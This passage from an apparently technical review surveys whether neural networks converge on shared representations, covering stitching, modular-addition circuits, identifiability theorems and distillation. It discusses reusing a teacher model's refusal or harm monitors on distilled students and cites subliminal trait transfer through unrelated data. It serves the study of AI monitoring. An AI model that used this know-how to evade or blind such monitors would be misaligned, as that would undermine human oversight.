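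Some stitches do fail, however. Random clusters stitched at the two earliest points of an ImageNet network gave accuracies below 5%, while those stitched at later points reached 97% to 100%. A successful stitch in the early layers of a realistic network is therefore better evidence than one near the output. This is uncertain, though, because Smith and colleagues trained each stitch only briefly and think longer training might have made some of the failed stitches work. Any failed stitch could mean that training did not find a map that exists.

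Their objection applies less to vec2vec, which learns its map without labels or pairs that show which clusters should match. It also applies less to steering vectors when researchers fit the map on general text and then test it on a behaviour they did not target in the fitting.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, proposed a stricter version of stitching that exploits differences in what networks ignore. For example, a network that classifies colour would respond identically to a red 7 and a red 4, while one that classifies digits would not. For each training image, the researchers start a second image from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for the original. They then train the stitch on these artificial images, with the receiver's own response to them as the target.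 If the receiver responds quite differently to the artificial images than to the originals, the stitch will learn the wrong map and do badly on ordinary images.

This test distinguished between networks that rely on different cues but had looked alike under ordinary stitching. It also showed less similarity than earlier studies had found between ordinary classifiers and those trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network. The experiments used small image classifiers, so they don't show how well the test would work for language models.

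### Two ways to add on a circle

Researchers can sometimes read the whole algorithm from the weights and activations of networks trained on simple arithmetic. A popular task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The model represented each number as points on circles and used trigonometric identities to add the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the "clock" algorithm and described a second one, the "pizza" algorithm, that starts from the same circular representation.

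To work through 8 + 7 modulo 12, place each number n at an angle of 30n degrees on a circle of radius 1. The two numbers have these coordinates:

- 8 is at 240°, or (−0.50, −0.87).
- 7 is at 210°, or (−0.87, −0.50).

The clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates. The new horizontal coordinate is the product of the horizontal coordinates minus the product of the vertical ones, 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. To get the new vertical coordinate, the algorithm multiplies each point's horizontal coordinate by the other point's vertical coordinate and adds the results, 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is where 3 lies.

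The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, (−0.68, −0.68), which is at 225°. Doubling this angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, so the answer is again 3. For 1 + 2, the average is on the opposite side of the centre, at 45°, and doubling again gives 90°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums cut the disc into slices.

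A network can approximate the doubling with ReLU neurons, because |cos θ| − |sin θ| is close to cos 2θ and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm has trouble with 4 + 10. The two points are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, which has no angle to double.

In general, if a network uses frequency k for addition modulo p, it places n at an angle of wn, where w = 360k/p degrees. The two algorithms then score a possible answer c roughly as follows:

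clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the first factor of the pizza score shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite. Real networks combine several frequencies, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on the others. Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart by checking whether a network's confidence depended on a − b. Networks with ordinary attention tended towards the clock algorithm, and networks forced to weight both numbers equally tended towards the pizza algorithm. Some networks ran several imperfect versions at once.

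These algorithms show that representation and computation can be only loosely connected. A clock network and a pizza network with the same frequencies can start from identical circles, so comparing their embeddings could give a perfect score even though their next steps differ. Conversely, two clock networks with different frequencies follow the same procedure but arrange the numbers differently. With p = 12, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 11 when k = 1, but 5 and 7 when k = 5, so these two networks would share few nearest neighbours.

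Later studies dispute that the clock and the pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify a number below 15. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a few frequencies together leave only one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), by some of the same researchers, compares whole groups of neurons and concludes that networks with the two kinds of attention learn equivalent representations and the same algorithm.

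The disagreement is partly about how much detail should count. The networks are alike in that they combine several partial answers, but they may differ in how each partial answer arises. How sharply trained networks divide into the two types is still an open question.

### Other group operations

Addition on a clock is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of ways to shuffle five cards, where one shuffle followed by another is equivalent to a single shuffle. In "A Toy Model of Universality", Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested small networks on several groups to see whether the networks always learn the same solution.

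Their proposed algorithm relies on a mathematical fact that every such group has sets of matrices that multiply in the same pattern as the operations themselves. Mathematicians call such a set a representation of the group, which is a different meaning from a network's activation vector. If M(a) is the matrix for operation a, a network can multiply M(a) by M(b) and compare the result with every candidate c:

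score(c) = trace[M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹].

The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, reaches its maximum when c is the right answer, because the product inside the brackets is then the identity matrix. For clock addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a separate set. For card shuffles, the simplest useful set assigns 1 to shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. This rules out half of the candidates, so the network needs other sets to find the answer among the rest.

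Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks all seemed to use this family of solutions, but networks with different random seeds learned different sets of matrices, and in different orders. The researchers call this weak universality. Someone who had studied one network could predict the kind of circuit in the next, but not which members of the family it would have.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) then disputed the description of the family itself in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They examined networks trained on shuffles of five and six items and reported a different algorithm. In their account, neurons track which block, or coset, of the group a shuffle belongs to. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that move the first item to the third position. The network then works out the answer from these cosets without multiplying matrices.

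Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found structure that earlier studies had missed, and used their explanation to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. The bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles of five items. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave them a useful bound.

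This history is a reason to be cautious about claims that two large models share a circuit. Even in networks with one hidden layer and an exactly known task, capable researchers found evidence for different algorithms. A partial match between an explanation and a network's activations wasn't enough to show which algorithm the network used.

### Shared information and its effect on answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for a similar gap in large language models. They tested 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Most measurements cover 14 of the models. They recorded activations at the last token of each problem, just before the model began its answer.

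One paper reported high CKA (0.875) in layers before the point where a simple readout could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and low CKA (0.274) in layers after it. The paper concludes that models encode a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer. This would make early circuits better candidates for transfer than late ones. But another comparison in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two results come from very different layers.

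Untrained versions of the 14 models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design and that training makes models less similar. The comparison shows that models can have a high CKA without having learned the same things, but it doesn't show how much learned structure they share. The similarity between untrained networks could reflect something superficial, such as the length or format of the problems, and the scores aren't corrected for chance.

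The lack of correction is also a problem for the most surprising result, that models were more alike on hard problems (0.897) than on easy ones (0.830). Mathematics showed the opposite pattern (0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones), and common sense showed almost no difference. In a related comparison, CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers than on problems where they agreed. The number of problems in each group varied between pairs of models, and CKA tends to rise as the number of inputs falls, so some of that difference could be an artefact of group size.

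The most relevant experiment tested whether shared information affects models' answers. Usama and Chang trained a readout on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The readout's predictions were correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the transferred signal was weak. Usama and Chang then removed the directions the readout used and counted how often the model's answer changed.

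The answer changed in only 1.5% of cases, but this figure comes from the five problems that all 14 models had solved. The rate was 5.5% on a wider set of problems that at least ten models had solved. Removing a single attention head changed up to 63% of answers in one model, but removing a head disrupts much more than information about correctness.

A small effect is not very surprising, because the directions predict whether an answer will be right, which is closer to a measure of confidence than to the answer itself. A model could lose this information and still give the same answer. The experiment is good evidence that the same information can be read out of two models even if neither depends on it much. It isn't evidence that models don't use most of what they share, since it removed only one kind of information.

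The results also don't fully agree with those from stitching experiments. Usama and Chang cite stitching as a method that fails in late layers, but Bansal and colleagues succeeded at every layer when they stitched networks trained on the same task. Late layers became incompatible mainly when the training labels differed. Given what Smith and colleagues later showed, a successful late stitch may be weak evidence of shared computation in either case.

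### Circuits with shared features

Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues found more agreement among vision models by comparing circuits directly. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, they trained what they call Universal Circuits on pairs of large vision models. Their method extends the cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary whose latents read a network's activations at one layer and contribute to the computations of later layers. The extended version covers two models at once and is also trained to preserve their outputs.

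For each class of image, such as "rabbit", the researchers pruned each model's circuit to the features that matter for recognising that class. They then kept only the features that appeared in both pruned circuits. These few hundred shared features preserved 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models.

Both models had several hundred other features that each belonged to only one model's pruned circuit. The models therefore shared many concepts that they did not rely on equally.

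Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred the ability to recognise a class from one model to the other without any gradient training in the second model. This tests the shared features by intervention, and the result is harder to explain as a coincidence of activations. The test still depends on a joint dictionary, which can make two models look more alike than they are, as crosscoders can. The 89% to 98% figure is relative to the circuits that the dictionary provides, and its importance depends on how well the same number of other features would do.

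These results don't contradict those of Usama and Chang. One study tested whether a single weak signal about correctness influences language models' answers, and the other selected the features that most influence a vision model's choice of class. Vision models may well share more of the computation for choosing a simple label than language models share for answering a reasoning problem, but neither study tested this directly.

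### Identical outputs from different internals

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found large internal differences between networks with nearly identical behaviour. They studied small networks that draw a picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. For each of these networks, the researchers used gradient descent to train a second network of the same architecture to draw the same picture.

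Because the only inputs are pixel coordinates, the researchers could compare the networks over the entire picture. The networks produced almost the same outputs but had different internals. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the face intact. Changing weights in the trained copy usually distorted the picture in ways with no clear meaning.

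Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internals a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network computes one regularity in several unconnected pieces, for example by drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. "Entangled" means that parts that should be independent affect each other. They contrast this with a unified factored representation, in which one component controls one meaningful property wherever it appears. They hypothesise that ordinary training often produces fractured entangled representations, even in large models, and that this may harm generalisation and later learning.

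The evidence for large models is only suggestive. The detailed comparisons cover three pictures and very small networks, and training on a single picture does little to encourage a network to learn general structure. Training on varied data might lead to more unified features. The experiment still resembles small-scale distillation, because the second network learned only from the first network's outputs and matched them almost everywhere without acquiring the same internal organisation.

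## Why networks might converge, and what matching outputs guarantees

A student network that copies its teacher's outputs could still end up with different internal representations, as Kumar and colleagues' picture-drawing networks did, unless something in training pushes it towards the teacher's. Some researchers have proposed pressures that could do this. Others have proved theorems about when networks with matching outputs must also have matching representations.

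### Three pressures on training

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons why networks might converge. These concern the tasks networks are trained on, the set of functions a network can compute, and training's bias toward some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can rely on fur, wheels or the usual background. If it must also judge size, count legs and recognise breeds, most of those shortcuts stop working. More data should have a similar effect, because each example adds a constraint. Predicting the next word also counts as many tasks, since finishing a recipe takes different knowledge from finishing a proof.

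The capacity hypothesis assumes that a training objective has one best representation. Small networks may be unable to compute it, so two of them can learn different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so two of them are more likely to both learn the best representation, even if their architectures differ. Networks with different objectives would converge this way only if those objectives have similar best representations.

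But larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, and the argument so far doesn't rule out a billion-parameter network that detects dogs in a needlessly complicated way. Huh and colleagues address this with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that networks are biased toward simple fits and that this bias is stronger in larger networks. Some of the bias comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, but networks seem to tend to learn simple functions even without them.

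The multitask argument has a gap, because even if a harder problem has few solutions, they may be very different from one another. Clock networks, for example, can solve the same addition problem using different frequencies. The pressures toward convergence may also be weaker for a small student distilled on a narrow range of inputs than for its teacher.

### The mutual-information argument

Huh and colleagues' proposed endpoint of convergence is the table of inner products that a contrastive learner reaches when it learns to tell nearby pairs of observations from random ones. Each entry is, up to an added constant, the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)).

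The logarithm appears because the network in effect estimates odds. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the ratio gives the odds that a particular pair is nearby. Suppose waves and sand each make up 1% of observations. They would form 0.01% of random pairs, so if they form 0.05% of nearby pairs, the odds are 5 to 1 and the PMI is log 5, or 1.61. Training pushes f(a)·f(b) towards the PMI plus an offset that could depend on a. Swapping a and b changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so the offset must be the same for every observation.

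The argument assumes the idealised world of separate events, unlimited data and perfect training. It also assumes that the world is smooth enough for some set of vectors to reproduce the PMI table, which isn't possible for every table. For example, an observation that rarely recurs soon after itself has a negative PMI with itself, but f(a)·f(a) can't be negative, so the constant must be large enough to offset the negative PMI.

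The least realistic assumption is that pictures and captions correspond one to one. It is needed to extend the result from one kind of input to the other, but not when a student model and its teacher process the same text. The bigger obstacle for language models is that they usually learn by predicting the next token, not by sorting pairs, so they require a different argument, which comes after an experiment on the multitask hypothesis.

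### A test with city coordinates

Real models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of tasks. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, therefore built a small artificial setting whose "world" was the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Small transformers received arbitrary codes for the cities and the answers to geometric questions about them, but not the coordinates. The seven tasks involved distances, angles, compass directions, triangle areas, perimeters, crossing lines and whether a point lies inside a shape.

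Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. Learning distances produced thread-like structures, learning angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and learning compass directions produced scattered clusters. A linear readout could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of the models, so these models held much of the same information in different geometries. CKA varied a lot even between models trained on the same task from different random seeds.

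Park then trained models on two or three tasks and compared only those with no task in common. Average CKA was clearly higher than for single-task models and levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. The single-task models had also reached high accuracy, so poor learning doesn't explain their differences. The exception was the crossing task, which Park left out of the comparison. No model learned it when trained on it alone, but models did learn it alongside any other task.

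This is good evidence for the multitask hypothesis in one controlled case. All the models had the same architecture and represented the same cities, so the bias that raises CKA in wider networks probably doesn't explain the result. But CKA mostly reflects the largest directions of variation, and in a model trained on all seven tasks these directions traced a map of the world. Similarity between the models' maps could account for most of the 0.85, in which case the score wouldn't show whether anything else the models encoded was similar.

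Park next tested whether the model trained on all seven tasks could learn new places. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, named Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of one task that included them, mixed with earlier training data. A model with a single map should learn each new city's location and use it in every task. Fine-tuning on angles improved the model's answers to Atlantis questions of every kind, but fine-tuning on distances improved only its answers to distance questions.

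Models fine-tuned on distances together with another task also did worse than models fine-tuned on the better of the two tasks alone. Park fitted a readout for coordinates on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. Its errors were nearly ten times larger when fine-tuning had included distances. Atlantis's location does not explain the errors, because a model that had Atlantis in its training data from the start placed those cities as accurately as any others.

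Park suggests that learning the new cities from distances led models to store them in directions outside the shared map, though the experiment didn't identify the mechanism. The distance task had also produced the most unusual representations when models learned it alone. The models were small and shared one architecture, and only one task clearly behaved this way. Still, the result matters for concepts that models learn late, such as refusals, which developers often train into a model by fine-tuning. Two models with similar representations from pretraining could store a later addition in different places.

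### When equal outputs force a linear relation

For models that predict a label or the next token, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that matching outputs can fix a representation almost completely. Their theorem applies to models of the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all outputs y′.

Here f(x) is the last representation before the output and has M entries, and g(y) is a learned vector for output y. Most image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2.

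Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′ and the same M, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input and output. Choose a reference output y₀. The ratio p(y|x) / p(y₀|x) is then the same in both models, and the sums in the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms gives

(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).

Each output y provides one such equation. Take M outputs and place the differences g(y) − g(y₀) in the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences in L′. The M equations become

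Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

If L and L′ are invertible, then

f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ.

The matrix A depends only on the output vectors, so the same linear map works for every input. This property is called linear identifiability. The two representations hold the same information, but distances and individual neurons may differ.

The matrices are invertible only if the outputs are diverse enough, which requires at least M + 1 of them. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 entries in its last representation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it meets this requirement. An image classifier with ten classes and a 64-unit final layer does not, because ten classes give only nine independent differences. Equal outputs therefore fix nine dimensions and leave the other 55 free. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that two such classifiers shared only about ten dimensions.

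Real training uses limited data and stops before reaching a perfect optimum, so Roeder and colleagues also checked how closely trained models follow the theorem. They trained pairs of models to match the top half of an image with its bottom half. Each pair's representations became more linearly related with more training data, and also as the number of hidden units grew from 64 to 8,192. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more alike under SVCCA than three earlier layers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to that comparison, because the four models differ in width.

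The theorem supports the claim that networks converge, but it doesn't show that the representation they share is accurate. As *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out, the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the factors that generated the data. Two models could therefore match perfectly and both misrepresent the world.

### Three gaps between the theorem and shared features

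**Only the last representation.** Researchers often look for concepts such as refusal in a model's middle layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, proved a weaker result for earlier layers. Suppose the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If training fixes the outputs, two networks' earlier representations will match, after a rotation, reflection or shift, to within

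ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model. With L = 0 the match is exact, but the guarantee weakens quickly. A distortion of 1% gives ε = 0.14cΔ, and one of 10% gives 0.46cΔ. Researchers can't easily measure L in a large model, and it is probably not small in language models. Many different texts lead to nearly the same next-token probabilities, so later layers have to bring distant activations together.

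Suppose a direction w in the first model tracks some concept, so that w·f(x) is high when the concept is present. The theorem guarantees that the direction w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw in the second model satisfies w′·f′(x) = w·f(x) on every input, so a researcher could translate the readout exactly. But the same holds for every direction in the space, including meaningless ones, so the theorem can't show which directions are features.

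Nelson and colleagues tried to recover the special directions with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which activations are as statistically independent as possible. They compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M and measured the mismatch as a fraction of the diameter of the activation space. The average error was 0.219 when the original axes were paired one-to-one and 0.150 with the best rotation. Applying ICA to both models before pairing gave 0.202, about a quarter of the improvement from the best rotation. For one pair of image models, ICA achieved 59% of the improvement from their best rotation. Activations seem to contain some information about which directions are special, but ICA recovered only a little of it in the language models.

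The proof requires the two representations to have the same number of entries. Marconato and colleagues have extended it to models of different widths, but the extension guarantees a linear relation only on a subspace. The theorem also requires every probability to match exactly, which no pair of trained models achieves. When closeness is measured by the loss that distillation uses, nearly equal outputs don't guarantee nearly equal representations.

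### Small KL divergence with different representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied the same family of models in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. They proved that two such models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them even when their last representations are far from linearly related.

Their construction starts with a model in which each input's representation is closest in direction to the output vector of its correct label. To make the second model, they shuffle the output vectors among the labels and move each group of inputs along with its label. Every input still gets the same top answer, but the other output vectors near it now belong to different labels. They then lengthen all the output vectors without changing the representations. Both models now give the top answer so much probability that their differences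 on the other answers hardly affect the KL divergence.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A teacher network and a student network sort images into four classes and have two-dimensional final representations. All images of a class have the same representation, and the class's output vector points in the same direction as that representation and has length ρ.

| Class | Teacher's representation | Student's representation |
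|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Car | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

For a picture of a cat, the teacher gives "cat" a score of ρ, "dog" and "car" 0, and "truck" −ρ. The student also gives "cat" a score of ρ, but gives "car" and "truck" 0 and "dog" −ρ. The KL divergence is ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ) for every image.

| ρ | Probability of the right class, in both models | KL divergence | Variation in the student's representation that the best linear map predicts |
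|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.182 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 50% |

The teacher has a direction for animals, since the sum of its two coordinates is 1 for cats and dogs and −1 for trucks and cars. The student gives practically the same answers, but its final layer has no such direction at any value of ρ. It places cats and dogs at opposite points, and does the same with trucks and cars, so no straight line can separate animals from vehicles.

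In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as they lengthened the output vectors from 3 to 18. The average canonical correlation between the two representations, which would be 1 for a perfect linear relation, stayed at about 0.001. They also proved that if each input has only one correct label, two models can both have an arbitrarily small loss on their training labels and still have dissimilar representations.

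Something similar happened in networks that they trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, but between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This pair shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical outputs can, because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1. The researchers had also restricted the representations to two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes.

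### A distance that counts unlikely outputs

The KL divergence misses these differences because it weights each output by its probability. When ρ = 10 and the input is a picture of a cat, the teacher assigns "dog" a probability about 22,000 times higher than the student does. Both probabilities are tiny, so the ratio adds almost nothing to the loss. But the derivation of the linear map gives every output the same weight, so a log-ratio between two very unlikely outputs constrains the representation as much as one between two likely outputs.

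Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a log-likelihood variance distance. For each output y, its main term is the standard deviation, over inputs x, of

log p(y|x) / s − log p′(y|x) / s′,

where s is the standard deviation of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) over inputs in the first model, and s′ is the same quantity in the second. A corresponding term swaps the roles of inputs and outputs. The distance is the largest of all these terms and a few others with very little weight. Dividing by s and s′ removes the effect of overall confidence, so in the invented example the main terms stay the same as ρ grows.

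Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity ranges from 0, when the representations match up to a linear map, to 1, when they are unrelated. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for 768. None of the CIFAR-10 networks came close enough for the bound to apply. They also note that the bound is not tight and that it requires a set containing every label but one.

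They used the distance to study model width in a simple classification task, where each label covered two opposite slices of a plane. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per hidden layer, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. The wider networks' output distributions were closer under the new distance and varied less between seeds, and their representations were more similar. This agrees with the capacity hypothesis and with Roeder and colleagues' results. The final representation had two dimensions in every network, so the experiment shows the benefit of wider hidden layers, not of a wider final layer.

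Similar behaviour does guarantee similar structure in some other formal settings. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies systems that take in actions, update a hidden state and emit outputs. Without restrictions, even systems with the same behaviour can have very different hidden states. But if the states are vectors that change linearly, the smallest systems for two similar behaviours map approximately onto a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Applying this to trained networks would require evidence that they contain such systems in their smallest form.

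### A narrower student with a small loss

A low but nonzero distillation loss doesn't guarantee that even the student's last representation resembles the teacher's, let alone that their middle layers are similar. Nielsen and colleagues show that networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations, but they constructed their examples deliberately. Gradient descent may rarely produce such a student, particularly if the simplicity bias is real.

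A student whose final layer is narrower than the teacher's may be unable to match the teacher's outputs exactly. Each model defines a table of log-ratios, log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x), with a row for each input and a column for each output. If the model's last representation has M entries, at most M of those columns can be linearly independent. A student with 512 entries therefore can't reproduce the table of a teacher that has 1,024 and uses them all, so its loss can't reach zero and the exact theorem never applies. Because the loss gives more weight to likely outputs, the errors will probably fall on distinctions among unlikely ones, such as whether a cat looks more like a dog or a truck.

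When a student model matches a teacher's outputs, some of the teacher's directions can be more safely assumed to exist in the student than others. Suppose the teacher refuses harmful requests by starting its answer with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". In both models, the log-ratio of these two words' probabilities is a weighted sum of the entries in the last representation. If the student matches that log-ratio across many requests, its final layer must have a direction that tracks the choice to refuse. This guarantee covers only the requests on which the models agree, and only the decision to refuse. The teacher may also have an earlier feature for recognising harm, and the student could reach the same decision without it.

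Distilling at a higher temperature makes the loss more sensitive to unlikely outputs. In the invented example, a temperature of 5 has the same effect as reducing ρ from 10 to 2, which raises the KL divergence from 0.0005 to 0.18. The loss would then penalize a student much more for not placing cats near dogs. Researchers who can see both models' full output probabilities can also compare the log-ratios for unlikely tokens before examining any activations. For models with hundreds of dimensions, this comparison could provide a warning but not a guarantee, because the bound requires almost perfect agreement.

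## How strong a prior convergence gives about a distilled student

Nielsen and colleagues proved that a student can have a small distillation loss and still represent its inputs very differently from its teacher, but their proof doesn't show how often this happens. To estimate the chance that a student shares a particular feature with its teacher, researchers can start from how often independently trained networks share features, then adjust for how a student differs from such a network.

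### From match rates to one student

Suppose a researcher has found a feature f in a teacher, such as a direction that tracks harmful requests, and wants a prior that a given student has a counterpart to f by some stated test. Studies of independent networks measure a different quantity: the share r of one network's features that pass the same test in another network. Using r as the prior takes three assumptions:

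- f is about as easy to match as the average feature behind r.
- The student resembles its teacher at least as much as the independent networks resemble each other.
- The test rarely misses a real counterpart and rarely accepts a false one.

The assumption about f is doubtful for the concepts that people most want to monitor. Many of the best matches between language models involve latents that fire on a single word or punctuation mark, so r is probably too high for an abstract concept. The assumption about the test often fails too, because separately trained SAEs can learn different features even from the same network. This makes r too low, but the two errors may not cancel.

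How closely a student resembles its teacher depends on how developers made the student. Training it on the teacher's output probabilities, and on the same kind of input, should increase the resemblance. Developers often build both models from the same base model, and the two then share many features before distillation begins. In a 2025 study of subliminal learning by Cloud, Le and colleagues, a student fine-tuned on number sequences generated by its teacher picked up the teacher's fondness for owls, although the sequences contained no reference to owls. The effect largely disappeared when the student and teacher came from different base models.

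A narrower student and narrow distillation data lower the prior. It is also lower for rare features, because they have little effect on the loss. Suppose a feature matters on one token in 100,000, and a student without it has a KL divergence from the teacher of 2 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. The missing feature adds only 0.00002 to the student's average loss. Missing a feature that matters on one token in 100 adds 0.001, fifty times as much, even if the KL divergence on those tokens is only 0.1. If the distillation data contain no harmful requests, a missing refusal feature may add nothing to the loss.

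### One student and three teachers

The most direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who examined a student's internals before and after on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token using its own probabilities. Training lowers the reverse KL divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), which weights each output by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Yu and colleagues estimated it from the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, so the student got no direct signal about tokens it would hardly ever have chosen.

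The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers distilled it separately from three teachers, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. One teacher, JustRL, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other two, Skywork and R1-7B, had 7 billion parameters and wider layers.

One study used a 32,768-latent crosscoder for each teacher and the two versions of the student to count how often each latent fired in the student before and after distillation, over 3 million tokens of held-out text.

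| | JustRL | Skywork | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently used latents whose firing rate changed by less than 20% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Latents that the student gained or lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents that the teacher dominated | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| Share of the teacher's lead in accuracy that the student made up | 80% | 26% | 9% |

The first row covers the roughly 15,000 latents per teacher that fired at least 100 times across the two versions combined. A latent counted as gained or lost if it fired at least ten times in one version and never in the other. A teacher dominated a latent if it had more than half of the latent's total decoder length across the three models, after correcting for width.

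The student did not acquire the 42 and 30 latents that its larger teachers dominated. Its average share of those latents' decoder length was 0.19 both before and after distillation, and no latent's share changed by more than 0.015.

Distillation did change how the student used latents that it already shared with the teacher. On a typical token, about one in ten of the active latents differed after distillation. With JustRL as the teacher, many of the largest changes involved words that mark a turn in a chain of reasoning. Compared with the original student, a latent for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the distilled student and 34% less often in the teacher. A latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often in the distilled student and 52% more often in the teacher. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation mostly reweights shared features.

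They tested whether such reweighting affects performance with a different pair, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Fine-tuning the student on 704 of the teacher's correct solutions before on-policy distillation improved the distillation, again without adding latents. They then added the change in latent activity from this fine-tuning to a student that had skipped the fine-tuning. Its average accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the fine-tuned student's 21.9%. Assigning the same changes to randomly shuffled latents did not help. The shared latents therefore affect the student's answers, at least for mathematics.

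These results are encouraging for reusing a teacher's monitor on its student, but mainly because the models were so alike to begin with. JustRL is a further-trained copy of the student, and the other two teachers come from the same model family. The models already shared features before distillation, which only preserved that sharing. A student trained from random weights, or from another company's base model, could start with much less in common with its teacher, and the experiment provides no estimate for that case.

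It is also a weak test of whether students can acquire a teacher's own features. The student learned a lot only from JustRL, which had no features of its own to pass on. It learned much less from Skywork and R1-7B, and its output probabilities hardly changed with R1-7B. The latents that these two teachers dominated included ones for titles of works, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts, which a student has little reason to learn from mathematics problems. A student that closed most of the gap to a larger teacher, on more varied data, might acquire more of that teacher's own features.

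The 42 and 30 latents were not necessarily missing from the student either. For the latent that fires on titles of works, Skywork had a share of 0.54 and the student 0.22, so the decoder direction was about two and a half times as long in the teacher as in the student. The student may have had a weaker version of the feature. The most lopsided example Yu and colleagues show is a latent for spaces and symbols in formulas, whose direction was about six times as long in the teacher.

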